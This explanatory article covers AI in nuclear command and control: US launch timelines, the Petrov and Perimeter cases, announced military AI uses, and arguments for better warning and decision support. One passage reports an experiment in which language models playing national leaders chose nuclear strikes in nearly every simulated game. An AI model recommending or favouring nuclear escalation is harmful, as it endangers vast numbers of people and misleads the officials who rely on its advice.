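# AI and nuclear decision-making: expectations, risks and the evidence from wargames

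## How are nuclear decisions made, and where could AI enter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear decision-making is the use of learning software at any point from the first sign of danger to a leader's choice about nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed governments have said that they will keep that choice with people. The uses that officers and researchers discuss most come before that choice, unlike the popular picture of a computer that launches missiles by itself. They include software that sorts sensor data, finds targets, drafts options for a president, or plays the president in a simulated crisis. The effects these uses could have depend on what people at each step do now and how long they have to do it.

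Nuclear decisions depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that warns of attack, supports a leader's decision and carries orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, NC3 comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its standard as "always/never": the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the damage, and no weapon must ever go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also delay a lawful order.

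### From detection to launch

Much of the decision is made years before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the president issues written guidance, military planners turn it into targets and strike options, and lawyers check the result. The options go into a "black book", carried in a briefcase (the "football") that a military aide keeps near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, and one former aide compared the shortened version to a Denny's breakfast menu.

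The time to respond to a nuclear attack is limited by the missiles' flight time, which is about 30 minutes from Russian territory to the United States and perhaps half that from submarines near the coast. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, estimated minute by minute the steps in the U.S. decision during a Russian attack.

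In the first minute an infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines. The data go at once to warning teams at three places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces; and the command centre in the Pentagon. By minute four the teams must rate their confidence that a nuclear attack is under way as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers spend the next five minutes getting the president and whichever advisers they can reach on the line for a warning conference. At about minute nine the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat, the options and the civilian deaths each option would cause, and recommends one. Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, and the president has until about minute seventeen to decide.

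The US guards against false alarms with a rule called "dual phenomenology", under which two independent sensors that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must agree. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only when both have detected the threat. But on Blair's timeline the president is already in the conference when the radar data arrive, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president could order a launch before then. The rule governs the military's assessment and does not require the president to wait for it.

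Once the president picks an option, officers in the Pentagon ask for a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit", which confirms the president's identity but doesn't unlock the weapons. They then turn the choice into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time and the unlock codes. Launch crews check the message against codes from their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, but only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Blair estimates that they would leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads land. Submarines would launch their missiles about ten minutes later, and no missile can be recalled after launch. Bombers would strike after eight hours or more.

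The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its brief on launch authority. Doubts about whether an order is legal would more likely lead to a discussion than to a refusal.

Blair's figures leave about seven minutes of the half hour for thinking. Other analysts say less than ten, and Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, says two or three at best. These estimates are outsiders' reconstructions of a largely secret procedure, and all of them describe the worst case.

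In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to treating that case as typical. On their account, staff move back and forth between assessing the situation and shaping options, the time available may be hours or days, and a launch is never the default. A president can also wait, because American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack. The more a state trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called second-strike capability, the less reason it has to hurry. This seems right about what a president may do, but the systems in place favor a quick launch. Blair (2007) described both the American and the Russian systems as geared to launch on warning, meaning that they would fire before the incoming missiles arrive, and called the process "going to war by checklist".

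### Slower crises

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, no missiles are in the air. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that this would most likely happen during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed opponent, perhaps one that had escalated further than anyone expected. Officers would then have time to ask questions, planners to write new options and advisers to disagree.

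*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use. Herman Kahn, an American Cold War strategist, arranged the possible steps as an *escalation ladder*. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) describes one version with 16 rungs and a longer one with 44, with a minor disagreement at the bottom and "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking and did not insist that his ordering was the only correct one. This matters because several experiments with AI players use a version of the ladder as their list of permitted moves.

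Strategists distinguish *tactical* nuclear use, against military targets in the area of fighting, from *strategic* use, against an opponent's homeland or long-range forces. No state has done either since 1945. Some scholars, notably Nina Tannenwald, credit a *nuclear taboo*, a norm against using these weapons at all. Others think fear of retaliation is enough to explain the record. The disagreement matters for AI because a machine does not fear retaliation, and researchers would have to test whether it has learned the norm.

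### Other states, and two Soviet cases

Arrangements in other countries vary considerably. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system that links hundreds of components to a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues. China's system is simpler and newer, so China can adopt current technology without refitting old hardware. India and Pakistan assign the decision to collective bodies led by their prime ministers and keep their command posts close to the political centre. This allows tight control but raises the worry that one strike could disable the whole system.

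The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The outline of the story comes largely from Petrov's own account, including a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*.

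The machine reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. It gave this information its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had information that the computer did not use. He knew that the satellite system was new and that the military had rushed it into service. Ground radars showed nothing, although that was weak evidence, because missiles would not rise above their horizon for some minutes. Most importantly, the system reported only five missiles, and Petrov had learned to expect a massive American first strike, since a small one would invite retaliation and destroy little. But recent events made an attack more plausible, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were as bad as they had been in decades.

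Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no power to launch missiles, but he worked at the assessment step, and his report shaped what people higher up would believe. No missiles came, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The Petrov case supports only a narrow conclusion. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, and his reasoning about the five missiles could have failed, because a small salvo aimed at command posts is a conceivable way to open a war. Analysts also disagree about whether a confirmed alarm would have led to a Soviet launch. The case does show that the sensors and software gave a false alarm while working as designed, and that the information that exposed the error concerned American intentions, for which the software had no input.

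The Soviet Union also built the system that comes closest to a machine with launch authority. Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", went into service in the mid-1980s. Ford, a former US arms control official, describes it as apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet soil and the system had lost contact with the General Staff. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the project, describes a system that left the final decision to people. Leaders switch it on during a crisis, and once its conditions are met, a few duty officers in a deep bunker decide whether to fire command rockets, which broadcast launch orders as they fly. The United States had fielded a similar device in the 1960s. Because the two accounts differ on the final step, it is uncertain whether Perimeter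 could launch without a human decision.

Perimeter's current status is also unclear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty, and Ford believes it still is, with the qualifier "as far as I know". One argument for the system was that leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In either version, Perimeter follows fixed conditions that engineers wrote in advance, unlike what people now mean by AI.

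### Fixed rules and language models

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from early on. Saltini and colleagues explain that in the American system, software compares sensor data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when the data exceed them. Such a program can be badly wrong, as the one Petrov was monitoring was, but its designers can predict which inputs will trigger an alert and trace an alert to the rule that produced it.

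With machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing out rules, and the program derives its own way of telling the examples apart. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. The task is still narrow, and the answers are easy to score.

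A *language model*, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. It can answer almost any question in words, summarise a hundred intelligence reports, or argue for and against a strike. It has no list of conditions for recommending a strike, and rewording a question can change its answer. It may also present false statements with full confidence, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls "confabulation".

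Agahi warns that AI may lack the political context needed to tell a launch from a threat. This concern applies more to the software of 1983 than to a language model, which is trained on a great deal of writing about politics. If asked about five missiles, a current model could probably produce both Petrov's argument and the argument about command posts. The hard part is judging how much weight to give each one during an alert.

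### Four places for AI

AI could first enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It could combine satellite and radar data, separate warheads from decoys, flag faulty sensors or route messages through a damaged network. Sources disagree about how far this has gone, partly because they define "AI" differently. The Federation of American Scientists counts the simpler forms already used in early-warning sensors as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first large AI project, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3.

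AI can also enter through the conventional intelligence and targeting systems around NC3. Many sensors and networks serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so a program that labels vehicles in drone footage may affect how a president understands a crisis. Shanahan is particularly concerned that the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them. Faster conventional targeting can also create nuclear risks. Ford gives the example of a strike on a command post that also controls nuclear forces, which the other side could take for the start of a nuclear attack.

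A third place AI could enter is the preparation of advice and options for leaders. Knight-Boyle reports that STRATCOM can now draw up a small new strike option fairly quickly during a crisis, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons for new objectives. Ford imagines a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for a person who decides. With it, a president could ask to spare certain targets and see the likely casualties within minutes. AI could also enter without a procurement programme, if a staff officer asks a chatbot to tidy up an assessment that is then passed up to leaders. The president would remain the "human in the loop", the person who must approve an action before it happens, but the value of that approval depends partly on who, or what, wrote the options.

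Finally, AI can enter through research and training. A *wargame* is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Researchers now run *model-played games*, in which language models play the leaders and choose moves, often from some version of Kahn's ladder. These games don't control weapons, and people have months or years to find an error in one, compared with minutes for an error in a warning system. The games' influence is slower and harder to trace, because it comes through what officers and officials come to believe about how a crisis would unfold and whether a machine's advice in one would be any good.

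## Why has interest in AI and nuclear choices grown, and what is in use?

Computers have helped the US military watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces this history from SAGE, a network of large computers that turned radar data into the tracks of Soviet bombers, to satellites that by the 1970s could distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from background heat. The current interest in AI and nuclear decisions is only a few years old. It began with a rebuilding programme and a new kind of software, and a series of events in 2026 brought it into the newspapers.

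### How the interest grew

The military is rebuilding NC3 and is only now replacing its many analogue parts with digital ones. Hays sees this change as both an opening for AI and a new weakness for hackers to exploit. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over ten years on running and modernising its nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), and NC3 is a major part of the modernisation. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told its annual symposium in August 2026 that current decisions would serve the country "for the next 50 to 70 years", as Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM*. Anyone who wants AI in the system, or wants to keep it out of some part, therefore has reason to speak up before the designs are settled.

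Before language models, military AI did narrow jobs. Project Maven, for example, which the Pentagon started in 2017, found objects in surveillance footage. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the debate expanded from AI that analyzes sensor data to AI that gives advice. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use language models to advise human strategists.

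General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, argued publicly for AI several times in 2024. In August he told reporters that it could help people analyse surveillance data, and that visitors to his headquarters would find no WOPR, the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*, according to The Washington Times (2024). In an October speech he said that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that in the same speech he asked for research into cascading errors between AI models, unexpected behaviour, and ways AI could enter nuclear decisions indirectly, which are much the same problems that worry critics.

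Cotton gave his clearest example in November 2024. If a president asked for something new, he said, he would now need a couple of hours to come back with an answer, and he would much rather say a couple of minutes. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes the remarks. The example applies to the slower kind of crisis, in which the president wakes the military. When missiles are already in the air, the options are already in the black book, so faster drafting would save little time.

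In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making. In the statement, which Hays reproduces, he also promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The promise is broad because it covers what a president is told as well as the order to fire. Congress had already written its own, looser policy into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that carrying out a president's order takes positive human action.

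Other officers have described the human role more narrowly. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2025 that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for an order, because a human operator could not work out which of many signals an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the data are right. These claims seem hard to reconcile for the same task, because an operator who can't identify the safe path would struggle to check the software's choice.

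Correll succeeded Cotton in 2025 and has continued to push for AI. At an intelligence conference in August 2026, he said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a "possibly existential advantage", and that AI would help people with key decisions without replacing them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech that opponents could use AI for targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". Correll talks more about a race than Cotton, who talked mostly about efficiency, though reports of a speech are weak evidence of policy.

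### The events of 2026

The Pentagon's tone has changed in the same way. In January 2026 it published a department-wide "AI-first" strategy, which the Federation of American Scientists reads as treating adoption as a race. The same month, American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Axios reports that this led to a public standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon, while a rival company, xAI, agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. In February, Payne's experiment made headlines because language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

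Agahi writes that the US military then used AI in the war with Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting faster. The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader and many senior commanders, and people on both sides of American politics praised its precision. But on 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The warning is fair, but the use of AI in the campaign does not by itself establish that AI picked out the school, or that people working without it would have caught the mistake.

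In September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted targeting under control, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. They were concerned about software that only recommends targets, as well as weapons that choose targets by themselves (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

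Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war there is not direct evidence about nuclear command. Daniel Boguslaw connects the two in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026), using government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the same kind of AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal. His main concern is "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy's missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on the launchers. The phrase dates to at least a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, so the goal predates the current software. The war did show that the United States can find and kill a country's leaders very quickly, and a nuclear-armed government would have noticed that whether or not AI was responsible.

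Public attention to AI in nuclear decision-making has grown much faster than the nuclear programmes. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also saw modest progress towards agreement that humans must control nuclear use, including a joint US-Chinese statement in November 2024. Neither development contradicts their 2024 argument, but so far there has been little practice to test it against.

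### What is in use in the United States

The strongest public evidence of AI inside NC3 concerns early warning. Thirty specialists met in Washington in February 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises their view that AI is already used in early warning and signals processing. Most of this is "classic", rule-based AI, and one of its uses is combining data from several command centres.

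There is less evidence that software that learns is in use. Scharre and Depp mention continuing work to use AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for its nuclear forces, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. They also concluded that much of the American system is too old to run current AI. According to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024), Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in bringing its data together because the formats don't match, and he presented this as something to fix before AI could be added.

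AI is much better established in conventional systems that would matter in a crisis. Maven and the targeting in Iran are the clearest cases. The Pentagon is also building networks that link sensors and weapons across all the services and use AI to merge the sensors' data. Hays notes that the Air Force's part of this effort has no formal place in nuclear operations, though its tools would suit them. Pentagon employees also have access to language models through GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, which has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. The number of users doesn't show what they use it for, but it makes the idea of a staff officer using a chatbot more plausible.

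A longer list covers what officials have announced or are studying:

- STRATCOM is developing what Cotton in October 2024 called AI-enabled, human-led decision-support tools. Correll's 2026 speech added wargaming systems that could quickly model missions.
- The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans in September 2026 for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss, according to Agahi.
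- The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, Hays writes.
- The Air Force wants one AI interface for the maintenance data of its Minuteman III missiles, which sit in about 60 separate systems. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026) describes the plan.
- Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports.

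The risks of these plans differ widely. If maintenance software misjudges a part, a technician has a good chance of catching the error. Participants in the 2025 workshop ranked maintenance among their lowest concerns and planning, targeting and decision support among their highest, because the latter three offer few real cases to learn from and may leave little time for checking.

As far as the public evidence shows, other uses are only proposals or fears. Hays imagines software that works through an opponent's likely reactions in near real time during a crisis. He also considers AI that would help verify the codes for permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American warheads, but points out that designers made those locks slow on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their argument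 recalls Perimeter, since an opponent may find a threat easier to believe if nobody can call it off. The Federation's 2026 roundtable included a machine with authority to launch in its list of possible uses to mark the extreme, and the American officers quoted above all reject the idea.

Secrecy limits this inventory. Hays writes that no unclassified description of modern permissive action links exists. In the published reports of their speeches, neither Cotton nor Correll identifies the decision-support software, the data behind it or the tests it has passed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tools Cotton described in 2024 are now in service, or how well they work.

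### Other nuclear-armed states

Evidence about other countries is sparse and consists mostly of promises. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that people will control nuclear decisions. Russia, the other major nuclear power, has not. As the 2025 workshop observed, the four countries have not agreed on what the promise means in practice, and it does not cover what software a country runs in its warning centres.

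No public evidence links Russia's Perimeter system to modern AI. In October 2025, President Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Poseidon must steer itself over long distances, but the test is not evidence that Russia lets software decide whether to attack.

Two academic experts spoke about China at the 2025 workshop, but the published summary lists no Chinese uses of AI. It instead discusses whether anything China does should change American plans. The question is reasonable, since a warning system that gives false alarms doesn't become safer when a rival has one too.

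The main public information about *Britain and France* is their commitment to human control, which does not describe either country's equipment. *India and Pakistan* have not made any of the four-power commitments. Their short missile flight times and recent fighting give them more reason than most countries to want faster warning, but this does not show that either has a programme to develop it.

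This evidence is uneven partly because American officers discuss their plans at open conferences, Congress publishes their testimony, and Washington research groups write most of the English-language studies. A short list of known uses in Russia, Pakistan or France is therefore a poor guide to how much AI is in use there, and it doesn't prove concealment. Some researchers are trying to cover more countries. Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, discussed the prospects for all nine nuclear-armed states in Reiner and Panda's *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, a September 2026 podcast.

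### Who studies the question, and who pays

A few organisations produce much of the public work, and foundations provide most of the money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for both of the Federation's meetings. The first had 30 participants. The second, in February 2026, had more than 60, and a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman also gave their views. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation with a long record in nuclear policy, paid for Hays's study.

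Reiner's institute has a project on AI and NC3 and presents its work to the people who run the system. Its team went to STRATCOM's 2026 symposium to discuss its emerging findings (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026). The institute also trains mid-career national security staff in how AI works. The first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes* (2026), left convinced that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields. The Federation's 2026 roundtable had similarly concluded that policymakers often don't know what current models can do and developers often don't know how nuclear operations work.

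Two older institutions also work on the subject, and Agahi draws on both. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a study in 2025 of how military AI affects the risk of nuclear escalation. The Carnegie Corporation had supported SIPRI's earlier project on machine learning and strategic stability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, has examined how AI might compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

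The funding matters, though it doesn't discredit the results. A funder that fears advanced AI will tend to pay for meetings about its dangers, just as a command that wants new computers will tend to describe their benefits. The Federation states that its reports reflect their authors' views, not those of the funder or the participants. A bigger limitation is that a roundtable records what informed people believe, often without naming them, and those people can't discuss classified systems in an open meeting. Such reports are therefore useful for learning what specialists worry about, but much less so for learning what a warning centre has installed.

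The latest work has moved towards practical rules. The November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine carried two features on AI in nuclear operations. One of them, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), treats human authority over nuclear launches as a principle that governments have already accepted and calls for agreements to turn it into working safeguards.

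## What do supporters expect AI to improve?

Supporters of AI in nuclear decision-making expect better warning, more time for leaders, better options and stronger deterrence. Nuclear uses of AI are still too new for anyone to measure these effects, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The case for each benefit therefore depends on assumptions about how sensors, leaders and opponents behave, and some are much more plausible than others.

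### Fewer false alarms

Supporters most commonly hope that AI will improve warning of a nuclear attack. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms, so software that spots faulty sensors would address a known problem. Even Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst who strongly opposes automated launch, supports using AI to sort intelligence. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), O'Brien points out that warning systems exist as much to reassure leaders that no attack is coming as to warn them of one.

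The usual reply, which Horowitz makes, is that engineers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, answer that existing sensors collect abundant data. Both points seem right. Satellites have recorded many test launches and space launches, so a program can learn what a missile looks like, but it has no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from.

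Even a very good detector faces a further difficulty, which is that real attacks are extremely rare. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Here P(attack) is the *prior*, the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm sounds, and P(attack | alarm) is the chance as estimated after it sounds.

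In an invented example, the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Over 10 million days, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real. If new software cut false alarms by 90%, there would still be about 100 for each real attack, and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

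If a crisis raised the prior probability of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, ten million such days would include 10,000 attacks. The original system would detect 9,900 of them and still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
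| Ordinary day, original system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| Ordinary day, improved system | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, improved system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |

The same alarm from the same machine is almost certainly false in one case and probably true in the other only because people held different beliefs about the opponent beforehand, which a missile sensor can't measure. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the siren and the red screen flashing "launch" that Petrov faced. He had to judge American intentions without the machine's help.

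The improved system would still be worth having, because it would raise a false alarm about once in 270 years instead of once in 27. But if it did raise one during a crisis, an officer would have more reason to believe it than a false alarm from the old system.

Nobody knows the real values. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on American warning systems, cautions that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that research can reduce uncertainty about how often a detector gives false alarms, but can't predict when the next will occur. The false-alarm rate could also change in a crisis, since O'Brien expects opponents to flood sensors with misleading data. If false alarms became ten times as common in the crisis above, the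 91% would fall to about 50%.

A second sensor can help more than better software. If an independent sensor with the same error rates also reported an attack on the ordinary day, the chance that the attack was real would rise from 0.1% to about 91%. The American rule of dual phenomenology is based on this logic, which holds only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. A program that merges satellite and radar data into one verdict could therefore weaken this protection, because an error in the program would affect how both sets of data are read.

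In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes software that would check an alarm from several angles, not only the technical one, and give officers any evidence that it was false. Sankaran wants to support the kind of judgment shown by people who doubted what they saw in 1983, including Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who did not raise readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and Sankaran would like officers in that position to have better information.

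The idea is attractive because it addresses the judgement that sensors don't provide, but it would be hard to test. Sankaran suggests training the software on past false alerts, and there are few of those. On the ordinary day in the example, a program that called every alarm false would be right 999 times in 1,000 but would miss the one real alarm.

### More time for the leader

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) of Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that AI in early warning could reduce nuclear risk by giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. A model can find patterns faster than a person and examine more data. The argument assumes that analysis takes up much of the available time and that leaders get the time saved.

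For missiles already in flight, the first assumption is only partly true. Satellites detect a launch within seconds, and Sankaran expects AI to bring only incremental gains in speed to an already advanced system. Blair's timeline puts a rough upper limit on the time saved. Warning teams have about three minutes to rate the threat after the first detection, so software that did this work instantly would add at most three minutes to the president's seven or so. That would be valuable, but most of the remaining time goes on reaching people by telephone and briefing them. The second assumption can also fail if commanders use the extra speed to act sooner.

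AI could save more time in the days and weeks before a launch. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) describes software that looks for launch preparations in satellite images. O'Brien gives an example of what sorting images faster might have achieved. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula that was known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba, shortly before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba, which probably had nuclear warheads on it.

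This is a better argument for AI than the half-hour missile attack. The evidence was already in the files, the task was to match one ship with another, and an analyst could have checked the match by looking at two photographs. O'Brien thinks that connecting such clues almost instantly would be invaluable in a crisis. Knowing about the warheads in Cuba might not have calmed anyone, though, since they were a reason to call off an invasion but also, for some advisers, a reason to strike quickly.

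Messmer's support is conditional. Neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, reach results in ways that people can't easily explain or repeat. An officer might therefore receive a warning sooner but have no good way to challenge it, and would then have to spend the extra minutes deciding whether to believe it.

### A wider and better-tested set of options

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, makes the most specific case for AI as an adviser. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes that the Pentagon use language models and other AI to estimate how an opponent would respond to each American move, but he rules out letting a computer decide on nuclear use. Such a system would need models of Chinese decision-making and of individual leaders, and assumptions about China's aims, both sides'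 forces and how much each side has at stake.

Peters illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose the United States is at war with China and considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68% chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance that it hits Hawaii with one. A planner who had thought the strike would not bring a nuclear response would see a 12% chance of one.

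The same method could help leaders de-escalate. In Peters's other example, China has used a nuclear weapon first, and the president wants a nuclear response that doesn't widen the war. The commander asks the model which of several strikes is most likely to end the fighting and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear attack, and treats the answer as one input among others.

Peters concludes that if AI can predict an opponent's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it would be hard to check whether AI can do this. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how often it rained, but there have been too few nuclear crises to test predictions this way. Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. A commander who saw 10% for the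 strike on Guam could not tell whether the true figure was closer to 1% or 40%.

This objection applies to human advisers too. A general who tells the president that China "probably won't go nuclear" has no better record, and the vague wording can make that harder to notice than a percentage would. Planners can also rerun a model with different assumptions and see which ones change the answer. So the more defensible benefit is that a model might find an enemy reaction or a less dangerous option that the staff had overlooked. The staff could then judge the idea on its merits, whatever probability the model gave it. Researchers could also score a model's predictions of how opponents respond to conventional strikes, since those responses are much more common than nuclear use.

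Saltini is more doubtful about current models, partly because they confabulate and partly because an operator may not be able to tell why a model recommends a particular course. Saltini therefore sees the most benefit in narrow tasks that have backups and human oversight by design. Predicting a Chinese leader's response to a nuclear strike is not that kind of task. In training and wargames, however, even confabulations could be useful, because they would present officers with unexpected situations. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists operational planning among the likely benefits, along with maintenance, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

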